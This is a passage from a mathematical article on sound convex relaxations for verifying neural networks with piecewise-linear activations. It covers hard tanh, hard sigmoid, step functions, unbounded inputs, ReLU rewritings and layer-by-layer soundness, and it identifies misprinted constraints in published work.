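which grows in proportion to the bounds, while the ReLU triangle's area, u·|l|/2, grows with their product. On [−2, 3] both areas are 3. On [−20, 30], the trapezoid has area 48 and the ReLU triangle has area 300. The reason is that hard tanh never leaves the strip between a and b, however far its input ranges.

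Hard sigmoid needs no separate proof. It equals hard tanh with the same a and b, minus a, divided by b − a. Shifting and rescaling the vertical axis turns straight lines into straight lines and convex sets into convex sets, so it also turns the hull of one graph into the hull of the other. If we replace y with a + (b − a)y in the table above and simplify, we get the hard sigmoid constraints:

| Bounds | Lower constraints | Upper constraints |
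|---|---|---|
| l < a < u ≤ b | y ≥ 0, y ≥ (x − a)/(b − a) | y ≤ (u − a)(x − l)/((b − a)(u − l)) |
| a ≤ l < b < u | y ≥ 1 − (b − l)(u − x)/((b − a)(u − l)) | y ≤ 1, y ≤ (x − a)/(b − a) |
| l < a and u > b | y ≥ 0, y ≥ (x − a)/(u − a) | y ≤ 1, y ≤ (x − l)/(b − l) |

PyTorch's hard sigmoid uses a = −3 and b = 3. For a pre-activation x between −5 and 7, the sloping constraints are then y ≥ (x + 3)/10 and y ≤ (x + 5)/8. At x = 3, where hard sigmoid reaches 1, the relaxation allows any output from 0.6 to 1.

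Formulas of this kind are easy to get wrong. In the four-constraint case for hard tanh, Antal and colleagues print the sloping lower constraint with a wrong sign. On [−2, 3] their formula gives y ≥ 0.5x + 0.5, but the correct constraint is y ≥ 0.5x − 0.5. The breakpoint test reveals the error, because at x = 3 the printed constraint requires an output of at least 2 and the function returns 1. Together with the other three constraints, the printed one leaves only the point (1, 1), so a verifier that used it would wrongly conclude that the neuron always outputs 1. The general theorem is unaffected, because the hull of the end points has the correct line as an edge. Their experiments could not have revealed the mistake, because none of the four benchmarks includes a hard tanh neuron.

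The workshop version, *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023), contains the same sign error and also gives faulty formulas for hard sigmoid. With a = −3, b = 3 and a pre-activation between −4 and 0, its upper constraint is y ≤ 0, although the function reaches 0.5 at x = 0. The 2025 article corrects this to y ≤ (x + 4)/8. Its text still describes the four-constraint case as the one in which the bounds l and u lie between a and b, but the formulas are right only when l < a and u > b. For bounds of −1 and 1, they would require an output of at most 0 at x = −1, where the function returns 1/3.

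Researchers who design new verifiers usually prove such formulas by hand. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that translates the soundness condition into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, which either confirms the condition or finds a bug. For a single piecewise-linear function, evaluating each line at the ends and breakpoints is a safeguard that takes much less work.

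### The best lines below and above the graph

The end-point method builds the hull by averaging points of the graph. The theorem of Salman and colleagues, which the previous section applied to convex functions, describes the same region by a convex function that bounds it below and a concave function that bounds it above.

At each x in [l, u], the lower function is the greatest height reached by any line that stays on or below the graph over [l, u], and the upper function is the smallest height reached by any line that stays on or above it. The region between the two functions is the convex hull because a closed convex hull is the intersection of all half-planes that contain the set. A half-plane that contains the graph is bounded by a line on or below the graph, a line on or above it, or a vertical line. These lines give the lower function, the upper function and the constraint l ≤ x ≤ u,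 respectively.

Checking whether a line belongs to the collection requires comparing it with the graph at infinitely many inputs if the function is curved, but the breakpoint test needs only finitely many comparisons if the function is piecewise linear. On the hard tanh graph over [−2, 3], a lower line qualifies if its height is at most −1 at x = −2 and x = −1 and at most 1 at x = 1 and x = 3. Its height at x = 1 is the average of its heights at −1 and 3, so it can't exceed (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. The line y = (x − 1)/2 attains this limit. This matches the result from minimality, where every convex relaxation had to allow the point (1, 0).

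Repeating the calculation at every x gives the two sides of the trapezoid:

- lower function: max(−1, (x − 1)/2)
- upper function: min(1, (2x + 1)/3)

Unlike with a convex function, the lower and upper functions each follow the graph on part of the interval and a chord on the rest. The lower function follows the graph along the left flat piece, then the chord from (−1, −1) to (3, 1). The upper function follows the chord from (−2, −1) to (1, 1), then the graph along the right flat piece.

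Tanh and sigmoid, the smooth functions that hard tanh and hard sigmoid approximate, have relaxations of the same kind. Bunel and colleagues derive the upper bound for the sigmoid. Over a wide enough interval, it is a straight line from the left end of the graph to a point t, where the line is tangent to the curve, and then follows the curve itself. No concave upper bound can be lower, because each point on the line is a weighted average of two points on the graph, and beyond t the bound equals the function. In hard tanh, the corner at x = 1 takes the place of t. Four linear constraints describe the hard tanh hull exactly, so it fits directly into a linear program, whereas no finite number of them can describe a curved side exactly.

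## What changes when the function jumps or its input has no bound?

The end-point method builds a relaxation from the two end points of every linear piece. If the function is continuous and the interval is bounded, all these points lie on the graph. At a jump, however, one of the adjoining pieces does not include its end point, and if the pre-activation has no upper or lower bound, the outermost piece on that side has only one end point.

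### The unit step

Take a unit step neuron that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, with l = −2 and u = 3. Its graph consists of two horizontal segments, one from (−2, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 1) to (3, 1). The point (0, 0) itself is missing, because the function returns 1 at x = 0. The method uses that point anyway. The hull of the four ends is a trapezoid with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 + x/2, y ≥ x/3.

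Antal and colleagues give the constraints for any threshold t, low value p and high value q. If l < t < u, they are equivalent to

y ≥ p, y ≤ q, y ≤ p + (q − p)(x − l)/(t − l), y ≥ p + (q − p)(x − t)/(u − t).

The sloping upper side joins (l, p) to (t, q), and the sloping lower side joins (t, p) to (u, q). The area is (q − p)(u − l)/2, half the area of the rectangle around the graph, wherever the threshold lies in the interval.

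A breakpoint at one of the bounds causes no problem if the function is continuous, but a jump there needs care. If u = t, the neuron returns p for x < t and q at t, and the last formula divides by zero. The hull is then a triangle with corners (l, p), (t, p) and (t, q), and x ≤ t replaces the last constraint. The 2023 workshop version by Antal and colleagues sets the output to p in this case, which is unsound because it leaves out (t, q). The 2025 article removes that rule but does not include the triangle.

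Jumps are common in networks built for small devices. Binarized networks restrict their weights and activations to −1 and 1, and quantized networks allow a few more levels. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022) develop exact encodings for such staircase-shaped activations in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*. The end-point method handles staircases too. Suppose a neuron returns 0 for x < 1, 1 for 1 ≤ x < 2, and 2 for x ≥ 2. Over [0, 3], the three pieces have six ends. Four constraints describe the hull of these points: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x − 1, y ≤ x and y ≤ 2.

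### Testing a line on both sides of a jump

The breakpoint test compares a line with the function at l, at u and at every breakpoint between them. If the function jumps at a breakpoint, checking its value there is not enough. For example, the chord of the unit step over [−2, 3] is y = (x + 2)/5. This chord passes the test as a lower bound because it equals the function at −2 and 3, and at x = 0 its height is 0.4, below the function's value of 1. But at x = −0.1 the chord's height is 0.38, above the function's value of 0, so the bound is unsound.

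The test must therefore check the limits from both sides of the jump as well as the value at the jump. At x = 0, the limit from the left is 0, and the chord fails because its value there, 0.4, is greater than 0. With this change, the test is again exact, by the same argument as for continuous functions.

The value at the jump usually equals one of the two limits, so it needs no separate comparison. The same is true if the value lies between the limits, as it does for the sign function, which returns −1 for negative inputs, 0 at zero and 1 for positive inputs. If the function returned 5 at zero instead, that value would lie outside the limits, and the test would have to include that point.

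The same care is needed when a verifier fixes a slope and shifts the line until it is safe. For slope 0.2, the difference f(x) − 0.2x is 0.4 at x = −2, 0 just to the left of the jump, 1 at the jump and 0.4 at x = 3. The tightest safe lines are therefore y ≥ 0.2x and y ≤ 0.2x + 1. If the verifier skipped the left limit, its lower line would be y ≥ 0.2x + 0.4, the same unsound chord as before.

Kern and colleagues have to handle jumps even when the activation function is smooth. Their tool shifts each straight piece of its approximation separately until the piece lies above the curve, which can leave jumps between neighbouring pieces. They point out that evaluating each piece only at its left end could miss the maximum, and their method considers both ends.

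### Smallest among closed sets

Antal and colleagues state their minimality result for all piecewise-linear functions, including those that jump. In one step of the proof, they claim that any convex set containing the graph must contain all the end points, which is false for the unit step. If we remove the corner (0, 0) from the trapezoid, the remaining set still contains the whole graph, and it is still convex because a corner never lies between two other points of the trapezoid. So the trapezoid is not the smallest convex set containing the graph.

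It is the smallest *closed* convex set containing the graph. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. The points (−0.1, 0), (−0.01, 0), (−0.001, 0) and so on lie on the graph and approach (0, 0), so every closed set that contains the graph also contains (0, 0). The rest of the proof works once "closed" is added. This requirement doesn't restrict a verifier, since linear constraints with ≤ and ≥ always describe closed sets.

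The gap in the proof does not affect soundness. Including the missing end only enlarges the region, which is always safe.

Anh-Nguyen and Huchette use the same argument for verifiers based on mixed-integer programs, which combine linear constraints with yes-or-no variables. These programs can represent only closed sets, so the encoding replaces each neuron's graph with its closure, which is the graph plus all its limit points. The encoded neuron may then output either the low or the high value at the threshold, so the encoding is the same whichever value the real function takes there.

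They note that the extra freedom arises only on a set of measure zero, a set with no volume. This is true of the inputs to the neuron, but a large set of network inputs can produce a neuron input exactly at the threshold. For example, a network that applies ReLU to x and then the unit step always returns 1, because ReLU never returns a negative number. For every x ≤ 0, however, the step receives exactly 0, where the closure also permits an output of 0. A verifier that uses the closure therefore can't prove that the network always returns 1, even if it is exact in every other respect. It might report x = −5 as a counterexample, but running the network on −5 would return 1.

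### When a bound is missing

Some properties leave an input unbounded. For example, a thermostat should turn the heating on at any temperature below 17 degrees, however cold it gets. A verifier can't replace the missing bound with −1,000, because a relaxation that contains the function down to −1,000 may not contain it below that. The exact ReLU encoding also fails, because its constraint y ≤ uδ needs a finite u. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette avoid the problem by assuming that each neuron's inputs lie in a bounded box.

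Suppose a ReLU neuron has l = −1 and no upper bound. For a finite u, the chord is y = u(x + 1)/(u + 1). As u grows, its slope approaches 1 and the chord approaches the line y = x + 1. This suggests the relaxation

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x + 1.

The relaxation is sound, but it is slightly larger than the convex hull of the graph. The chord from (−1, 0) to (u, u) has height u/(u + 1) at x = 0, which is 0.99 for u = 99 and 0.999 for u = 999. The hull therefore contains points arbitrarily close to (0, 1), but not (0, 1) itself. That point lies on the line y = x + 1, and every graph point except (−1, 0) lies strictly below this line, so no weighted average of graph points can equal (0, 1). For the same reason, the hull lacks its entire upper side except the corner (−1, 0), so it is not closed, even though ReLU is continuous. On a bounded interval, the hull of a continuous piecewise-linear function's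 graph is the hull of finitely many points, which is always closed.

### End points and directions

Antal and colleagues use cones and Minkowski sums to construct such regions in general. A cone is a set of vectors that contains every weighted sum of its members with nonnegative weights. One nonzero vector generates a ray from the origin, and two that point in different but not opposite directions generate a wedge. The Minkowski sum A ⊕ B of two sets A and B is the set of all sums of a point in A and a point in B. If A is a segment and B is a ray from the origin, A ⊕ B is the region the segment sweeps out as it slides in the ray's direction.

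The Minkowski–Weyl theorem connects these ideas with linear constraints. It says that finitely many linear inequalities describe a non-empty set exactly when the set has the form

conv(V) ⊕ cone(D),

where V is a finite set of points, D is a finite set of vectors, conv(V) is the convex hull of V, and cone(D) is the cone generated by D. A region built from points and directions is therefore always one that a linear-programming solver can use.

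For the relaxation, V contains the finite ends of the pieces, as before, and D contains one direction for each piece that runs to infinity. If the last piece has slope mₙ and runs to infinity on the right, its direction is (1, mₙ). If the first piece has slope m₁ and runs to infinity on the left, its direction is (−1, −m₁), because a step to the left changes the height by −m₁. For ReLU with l = −1 and no upper bound, V consists of (−1, 0) and (0, 0), and D consists of (1, 1). Sliding the segment between the two points along (1, 1) sweeps out exactly the region defined by the three constraints above.

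Containment holds because the hull of V contains every bounded piece, and we can reach any point on an unbounded piece by moving from the piece's finite end along the piece's direction.

Antal and colleagues also prove, as their Proposition 3.2, that no tighter relaxation exists. Their proof considers only "convex and linear" regions, but it concludes that the region is the minimal convex set, which the ReLU example rules out. As with jumps, the result is correct for closed convex sets. To see why, let S be a closed convex set containing the graph, let v be any point of S, and let d be the direction of an unbounded piece with finite end p. For every whole number N, the point p + Nd is on the graph and therefore in S. If we give this point the weight 1/N and v the weight 1 − 1/N, their average is

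v + d + (p − v)/N.

These averages are in S, and they approach v + d as N grows. Since S is closed, it contains v + d. The same argument works for any positive multiple of d. We can therefore start from any point in the hull of V and add the directions one after another without leaving S, so S contains the whole region.

The table gives the resulting constraints for three functions. The hard tanh row applies when the interval covers all three pieces.

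| Function | No lower bound, x ≤ u | No upper bound, x ≥ l | Neither bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 0 ≤ γ < 1 | y ≥ γx, y ≥ x, y ≤ γx + (1 − γ)u | y ≥ γx, y ≥ x, y ≤ x − (1 − γ)l | y ≥ γx, y ≥ x |
| Unit step from 0 to 1 at x = 0 | y ≥ 0, y ≤ 1, y ≥ x/u | y ≥ 0, y ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 − x/l | y ≥ 0, y ≤ 1 |
| Hard tanh | y ≥ a, y ≤ b, y ≥ a + (b − a)(x − a)/(u − a) | y ≥ a, y ≤ b, y ≤ a + (b − a)(x − l)/(b − l) | y ≥ a, y ≤ b |

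Losing an input bound can make a relaxation much less precise. For a unit step with input bounds −2 and 3, the relaxation allows an output of at most 0.5 at x = −1. Without the lower bound, it allows any output from 0 to 1 at x = −1 and at x = −1,000,000.

### When can a line bound the function everywhere?

Leaky ReLU has no upper constraint in the last column because its leftmost slope m₁ is less than its rightmost slope mₙ. Suppose the line y = αx + β is an upper bound on f over the whole real line. Far to the right, f has slope mₙ, so the line stays above f only if α ≥ mₙ. Far to the left, f has slope m₁ and x is negative, so the line stays above f only if α ≤ m₁. Both conditions can hold only if m₁ ≥ mₙ.

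This condition is also sufficient. If α lies between mₙ and m₁, the difference f(x) − αx never increases as we move outwards along either unbounded piece. Its least upper bound is therefore the largest of its values and limits at the finite ends of the pieces, and setting β to that bound gives a sound upper line. For a lower line, the inequalities reverse, so one exists exactly when m₁ ≤ mₙ.

ReLU has end slopes 0 and 1, and absolute value has end slopes −1 and 1, so both have lower lines but no upper line. The concave version of leaky ReLU with γ = 3 has end slopes 3 and 1, so it has upper lines but no lower line. Hard tanh, hard sigmoid and the unit step have slope 0 at both ends, so they can have both upper and lower lines, but only horizontal ones.

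The cone leads to the same result. The two directions (−1, −m₁) and (1, mₙ) add up to (0, mₙ − m₁). For ReLU this is (0, 1), which points straight up, so the relaxation has no upper bound at any x. A verifier that needs one lower and one upper line for each neuron therefore can't relax a ReLU whose pre-activation is unbounded on both sides. If one bound is finite, both lines exist, and the breakpoint test needs one extra comparison. For x ≥ l, an upper line must pass the test at the finite ends and also have a slope of at least mₙ.

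### Two misprinted rules

The publisher's version of the 2025 article contains two entries that fail these checks. In the table of end points and directions, Antal and colleagues print the left-hand direction as (−1, m₁) instead of (−1, −m₁). Leaky ReLU with γ = 0.1 returns −1 at x = −10. Ten steps from (0, 0) along the correct direction, (−1, −0.1), lead to that point on the graph, (−10, −1), but the printed direction leads to (−10, 1). If u = 2, the region built from the printed direction allows only outputs from 1 to 3.2 at x = −10, so it excludes the true output. The correct region allows outputs from −1 to 0.8.

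The misprint makes no difference for ReLU, hard tanh, hard sigmoid or the unit step, because m₁ is 0 for all of them. It also doesn't undermine Proposition 3.2, whose proof requires the direction to run along the unbounded piece.

The other error concerns hard sigmoid when there is no lower bound and u lies between a and b. The printed upper constraint is y ≤ u, but u is an input and the constraint should limit the output. The correct constraint is y ≤ f(u), or

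y ≤ (u − a)/(b − a).

The article's rule for finite bounds approaches this constraint as l goes to −∞. With a = −3, b = 3 and u = 0, hard sigmoid reaches 0.5, but the printed rule requires y ≤ 0. Together with the lower constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ (x + 3)/6, this excludes every x above −3, so a verifier would report that the neuron always returns 0. If u = −1, the constraints contradict each other, and the verifier would report every property as proved. For these values of a and b, the printed rule is sound only when u is at least 0.6. The mirrored rule for a missing upper bound has the same fault, since it uses y ≥ l instead of y ≥ f(l).

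The constraint y ≤ u is correct for hard tanh, which returns u when u lies between a and b. It seems to have reached the hard sigmoid table through the 2023 workshop version, where Antal and colleagues printed the hard tanh constraints unchanged as the rules for hard sigmoid. The 2025 article replaced most of them but kept this one. In the article's hard tanh table, the sloping constraint in the row for no lower bound and u > b also repeats the sign error from the bounded case.

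The published experiments could not have exposed these errors. The tests with unbounded inputs used networks with ReLU and, in one case, a unit step. Antal and colleagues had not yet implemented the relaxed analysis for arbitrary piecewise-linear functions, so no test ran the rule with the wrong direction. Link's 2025 thesis from the same group, *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR*, builds on the same software but covers only ReLU and the four other named functions, and it requires bounded sets.

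## Can every piecewise-linear function be rewritten with ReLUs instead?

Every misprint described so far sits in a formula that someone worked out by hand for one particular activation function. A verifier that supports only ReLU could do without such formulas if we rewrote the other functions in terms of ReLU. For hard tanh with limits −1 and 1, this takes one line:

hard tanh(x) = −1 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1).

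When x is below −1, both ReLUs return 0 and the result is −1. Between −1 and 1, only ReLU(x + 1) is active, so the result is −1 + (x + 1) = x. Above 1, the other ReLU subtracts x − 1, which leaves 1.

### A sum of shifted ReLUs

The same idea works for any continuous piecewise-linear function f of one input. Let its slopes from left to right be m₁, …, mₙ, let its breakpoints be b₁ < … < bₙ₋₁, and let f₁ be its leftmost piece, extended across the whole line. Then

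f(x) = f₁(x) + (m₂ − m₁) ReLU(x − b₁) + … + (mₙ − mₙ₋₁) ReLU(x − bₙ₋₁).

To the left of b₁, every ReLU is zero, so the formula returns f₁(x). Each time x passes a breakpoint bᵢ, one more ReLU switches on and changes the slope from mᵢ to mᵢ₊₁. The two sides of the equation therefore agree on the leftmost piece and have the same slope on every later piece. Since both are continuous, they agree everywhere.

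The formula uses n − 1 ReLUs and an affine term. A plain layered network has no direct connection from input to output, so it must also build the affine term from ReLUs. One extra ReLU is enough, because −m₁ ReLU(b₁ − x) + m₂ ReLU(x − b₁) + f(b₁) reproduces the two leftmost pieces. For absolute value, this gives ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x). Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* that one hidden layer with n ReLUs is always enough for n pieces, and that n − 1 is the least possible, since each ReLU adds at most one breakpoint.

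Piecewise-linear functions of several inputs can also be rewritten with ReLUs. Arora and colleagues build the ReLU versions from maximums of affine functions, with a depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) proves that two hidden layers are always enough.

The rewritten function needs no new soundness argument because each ReLU has its own triangle relaxation. If x lies in [l, u], the triangle for ReLU(x − b) uses the bounds l − b and u − b.

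ReLU networks compute only continuous functions, so they cannot represent functions that jump, such as the unit step. We could replace the step with a steep ramp, but the verifier would then prove facts about the ramp. Rewriting also causes problems when x has neither a lower nor an upper bound. A ReLU then has no upper line, so the relaxation allows either ReLU in the hard tanh formula to be arbitrarily large, and the output can be any number. The direct relaxation of hard tanh still limits the output to between −1 and 1.

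### Two-piece bounds and leaky ReLU

A similar trick turns a bound into part of a network. Suppose a verifier uses an upper bound y ≤ h(x), where h has slope m₁ up to a point p and slope m₂ after it. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* writes h with one leaky ReLU:

h(x) = h(p) + m₂ · LeakyReLU(x − p), with γ = m₁/m₂.

The slope is m₂ to the right of p and m₂ · (m₁/m₂) = m₁ to the left. Layers compute equations, so we express the inequality y ≤ h(x) by adding a variable a ≤ 0 and writing y = h(x) + a. If the verifier treats a as an additional input to the network, the bound becomes an ordinary layer with a restricted input.

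The formula in the paper is correct, but its step-by-step encoding omits the factor m₂, which would make the bound unsound. For example, the sigmoid on [−4, 4] has an upper bound h with h(0) = 0.5, slope 0.1 to the left of 0 and slope 0.25 to the right, which gives γ = 0.4. At x = −4, the correct encoding gives 0.5 + 0.25 · 0.4 · (−4) = 0.1, which is above the sigmoid's value of 0.018. Without m₂, the upper bound is 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1, which excludes the true output.

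The division also fails if m₂ = 0. The paper avoids this by keeping both slopes positive. A plain ReLU works for any pair of slopes, since h(x) = h(p) + m₁(x − p) + (m₂ − m₁) ReLU(x − p).

### When rewriting costs nothing

Rewriting preserves soundness, but does it preserve precision? For convex functions it does. If f is convex on [l, u], its slopes increase from left to right, so every weight wᵢ = mᵢ₊₁ − mᵢ is positive. Let rᵢ stand for the relaxed output of ReLU(x − bᵢ), and let cᵢ be the chord of that ReLU over [l, u]. The triangle requires

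ReLU(x − bᵢ) ≤ rᵢ ≤ cᵢ(x).

We multiply each of these by wᵢ, add them up and add f₁(x) to both sides. The left-hand sides then sum to f(x) by the decomposition, and the right-hand sides sum to a straight line because each cᵢ is affine. Each cᵢ equals its ReLU at l and at u, so the line passes through (l, f(l)) and (u, f(u)), which makes it the chord of f. The output y can take any value between f and this chord, since each rᵢ can take any value in its range. The relaxed region is therefore the region between f and its chord, which is the convex hull.

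The earlier example max(−x − 1, 0, x − 1) equals −x − 1 + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1). Over [−2, 3] the two ReLU chords are 0.8(x + 2) and 0.4(x + 2). Adding −x − 1 gives 0.2x + 1.4, which equals the earlier chord (x + 7)/5.

The proof requires all the ReLUs to share the same input and the same interval. If the verifier used the looser bounds −4 ≤ x ≤ 3 for ReLU(x + 1) alone, that chord would equal 8/7 at x = −2 instead of 0. The relaxation would still be sound, but it would allow an output of about 2.14 at that point, where the function equals 1.

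For concave functions all the weights are negative, and the same argument works upside down.

### What mixed signs cost

Hard tanh can be written as a sum of ReLUs with one positive and one negative weight. On [−2, 3], let r₁ and r₂ be the relaxed outputs of ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x − 1), so that y = −1 + r₁ − r₂. For a given x, y is largest when r₁ is on its ReLU's chord and r₂ is on its ReLU's graph. At x = 1 this gives r₁ = 2.4 and r₂ = 0, so y = 1.4, although hard tanh never exceeds 1. At x = −1, putting r₁ on the graph and r₂ on the chord gives y = −1.4.

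The region is a quadrilateral with corners (−2, −1), (−1, −1.4), (3, 1) and (1, 1.4). Its area is 5, compared with 3 for the hull. At each x, r₁ and r₂ can vary independently, so the vertical gaps of the two triangles add up regardless of the weights' signs. The triangles have areas 2 and 3, which sum to the region's area of 5.

The difference is much larger with wider bounds. On [−20, 30], the hull of hard tanh has area 48, but the rewritten version has area 599 and allows an output of about 12 at x = 1, although hard tanh never exceeds 1. Adding the constraints −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 keeps the output within hard tanh's range but does not recover the hull. On [−2, 3], for example, these constraints reduce the area only from 5 to about 4.17.

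This loss is unavoidable when the sum contains unstable ReLUs with weights of both signs. The positive terms sum to a convex function g and the negative ones to −h, with h convex, so f = g − h up to an affine term. The upper side of the relaxed region is the chord of g from l to u, minus h, and it has a corner at each breakpoint of h. Every corner of the hull lies on the graph of f, but these corners lie above it because g is strictly below its chord inside the interval.

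Often only some of the ReLUs are unstable. For instance, on [−2, 0.5], hard tanh is convex and ReLU(x − 1) is always zero, so rewriting does not loosen the relaxation. Even when rewriting does loosen it, a complete verifier gets exact answers once it has fixed every ReLU as on or off. Two ReLUs have four on-off combinations, while hard tanh has three pieces, but the solver can discard the extra combination because no x is both below −1 and above 1.

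*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an even simpler case. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always returns 0. But for x between −1 and 1, the two triangle relaxations allow any output from −0.5 to 0.5, because the verifier treats the two copies as separate neurons.

### Two ReLUs in sequence

Hard tanh has another ReLU version, which places one ReLU inside the other:

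hard tanh(x) = 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(x + 1)).

It is a special case of a ramp in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024). The inner ReLU clips everything below −1, and the outer one clips everything above 1.

Even interval arithmetic, which records only the smallest and largest value of each neuron, gives the exact output range for the nested ReLUs. For x in [−2, 3], the inner ReLU lies in [0, 4], so 2 minus it lies in [−2, 2], the outer ReLU lies in [0, 2], and the output lies in [−1, 1]. For the sum of shifted ReLUs, interval arithmetic gives the wider range −1 + [0, 4] − [0, 2] = [−3, 3].

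With triangles, the nested version has the constraints

y ≥ −1, y ≥ (x − 1)/2, y ≤ 1, y ≤ 0.8x + 0.6.

The lower side is the same as the hull's. The upper side is slightly too high, since the hull has y ≤ (2x + 1)/3.

| Treatment of hard tanh on [−2, 3] | Range from intervals | Range from triangles or hull | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hull | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 3 |
| Nested ReLUs | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 3.5 |
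| Sum of shifted ReLUs | −3 to 3 | −1.4 to 1.4 | 5 |

Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different bounds from the same verifier. The choice of network can matter more than the choice of relaxation, since interval bounds on the nested version are tighter than those from the triangle relaxation on the sum.

Reflecting the nested formula gives −1 + ReLU(2 − ReLU(1 − x)), which is also hard tanh. Its relaxation has the correct upper side and a loose lower side. A verifier that imposed both nested versions on the same x and y would recover the hull exactly, but it would need four ReLU triangles where four linear constraints would be enough.

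### Which functions have an exactly analysable network?

Baader and colleagues ask which functions can be written as a ReLU network that a given relaxation analyzes precisely. They call an analysis precise if it computes the exact minimum and maximum of the output on every input interval, or on every box if there are several inputs. This is weaker than requiring the relaxation to match the convex hull, and the nested hard tanh satisfies it even though its relaxation has a larger area than the hull.

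Their results for functions of one input are as follows. "Yes" means that every function in the class has such a network. The DeepPoly method keeps one lower and one upper line for each neuron, and each variant here always uses the same lower line, either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x.

| Relaxation | Monotone | Convex | All continuous piecewise-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly, fixed lower line | yes | yes | open |
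| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Hull of all ReLUs in the layer together | yes | yes | yes |

The result for monotone functions uses the nested ramps. An increasing function is a constant plus a sum of ramps, one for each piece. All the ramps are smallest at l and largest at u, so the verifier gets exactly [f(l), f(u)] when it adds their intervals to the constant.

Interval analysis can give loose bounds when |x| is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1], each term ranges from 0 to 1, so the analysis allows a sum of 2. The true maximum is 1 because the two terms are never positive at the same time. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no ReLU network for |x| avoids this imprecision on every interval.

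Triangles are exact for convex functions, by the argument about chords above, and they also leave much more freedom in choosing the network. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), each ReLU in the sum can face left or right if we adjust the affine term, so a convex function with k breakpoints has 2ᵏ encodings of this kind, all with the same triangle relaxation. The direction matters with the fixed lower line y ≥ 0. Writing |x| as −x + 2 ReLU(x) then gives the lower bound −x, which falls to −1 at x = 1, while ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives the correct lower bound of 0. Baader and colleagues prove that only one sum of ReLUs is precise for this relaxation, the one in which every ReLU opens away from the function's minimum.

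They suggest that training with tighter relaxations could therefore produce better verifiable networks. This is a hypothesis, since the best training methods at the time all used intervals, and tighter relaxations had proved harder to optimise.

With two or more inputs, the triangle relaxation fails for every class in the table, and even for functions that are both monotone and convex. For example, no finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) is precise under this relaxation.

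The proof examines the line x₁ = x₂, where the maximum switches from one input to the other. A finite ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so some point on this line has a small box around it in which every ReLU either is stable or switches exactly on the line. Within the box, all the unstable ReLUs depend on x₁ − x₂ alone. Baader and colleagues show that one can merge them, layer by layer, into a single ReLU without enlarging the relaxed region. The resulting network is an affine function plus a multiple of ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the only such network that computes the maximum is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On a box with sides of length s, the chord of this ReLU is (x₁ − x₂ + s)/2, so the upper bound exceeds the true maximum by s/2 at the corner where both inputs are largest. On [0, 1]², for example, the bound is 1.5 instead of 1. The original network's relaxation is at least as loose as the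 simplified one's, so it is imprecise too.

The theorem rules out exact bounds, but close ones remain possible. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a bounded closed region and any error ε > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within ε of the true range on every box. The construction needs wider networks as ε shrinks. Max itself is easy to bound without any relaxation, because it never decreases when either input increases, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives the exact range.

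The requirement that one network work for every box is essential. Mao and colleagues fix the input set in advance and prove that every continuous piecewise-linear function then has a ReLU network with exact bounds, provided the verifier relaxes each layer as a whole. Their construction computes the function's true minimum m and maximum M on the set and appends the layers

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − M),

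which is hard tanh with limits m and M, written as a sum. They present this as something that single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve, citing the theorem about max. But for a fixed input set, single-neuron relaxations can achieve it too, if we use the nested version of the clipping step. On [0, 1]², the triangle bounds x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) by 0 and 1.5. Feeding the result v into 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(v)) leaves the function unchanged on this box and gives the exact range from 0 to 1, even if the verifier uses only intervals for the added layers. On the smaller box [0, 0.5]² the clipping has no effect, and the upper bound is 0.75 instead of 0.5, as the theorem of Baader and colleagues leads one to expect.

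Neither version of the clipping step helps in practice, because building it requires the exact minimum and maximum that the verifier is meant to find. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this for their version.

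## How do sound neurons make a sound network, and how much does it prove?

Each relaxation so far covers one activation, but a network applies hundreds of them, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. A verifier has to chain the relaxations without excluding any value the network can actually produce. Each neuron's pre-activation bounds also depend on all the earlier layers.

### Induction over the layers

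Suppose the verifier has a set S that contains every vector the previous layer can produce. The next layer first applies an affine map, which takes x to Wx + b. Let Z be the image of S under this map. Since S contains every possible output of the previous layer, Z contains every pre-activation vector that can occur. If S is convex, so is Z, because an affine map sends the segment between two points to the segment between their images.

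The activations come next. For each neuron j, the verifier needs bounds lⱼ and uⱼ that hold for every z in Z, and a region Rⱼ that contains the graph of the activation function f over [lⱼ, uⱼ]. The new set S′ consists of all vectors y for which some z in Z satisfies

(zⱼ, yⱼ) ∈ Rⱼ for every j.

When the real network runs on a permitted input, the layer's pre-activation vector z is in Z and each component zⱼ is within its bounds, so each pair (zⱼ, f(zⱼ)) is in Rⱼ. S′ therefore contains the layer's true output, and the same argument applies to the next layer with S′ in place of S. The first S is the set of permitted inputs, so if the last S′ contains no forbidden output, the network never produces one from a permitted input.

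As with a single neuron, containment alone is enough for soundness. If Z and all the regions Rⱼ are convex, S′ is convex too, which lets the verifier keep using linear programming.

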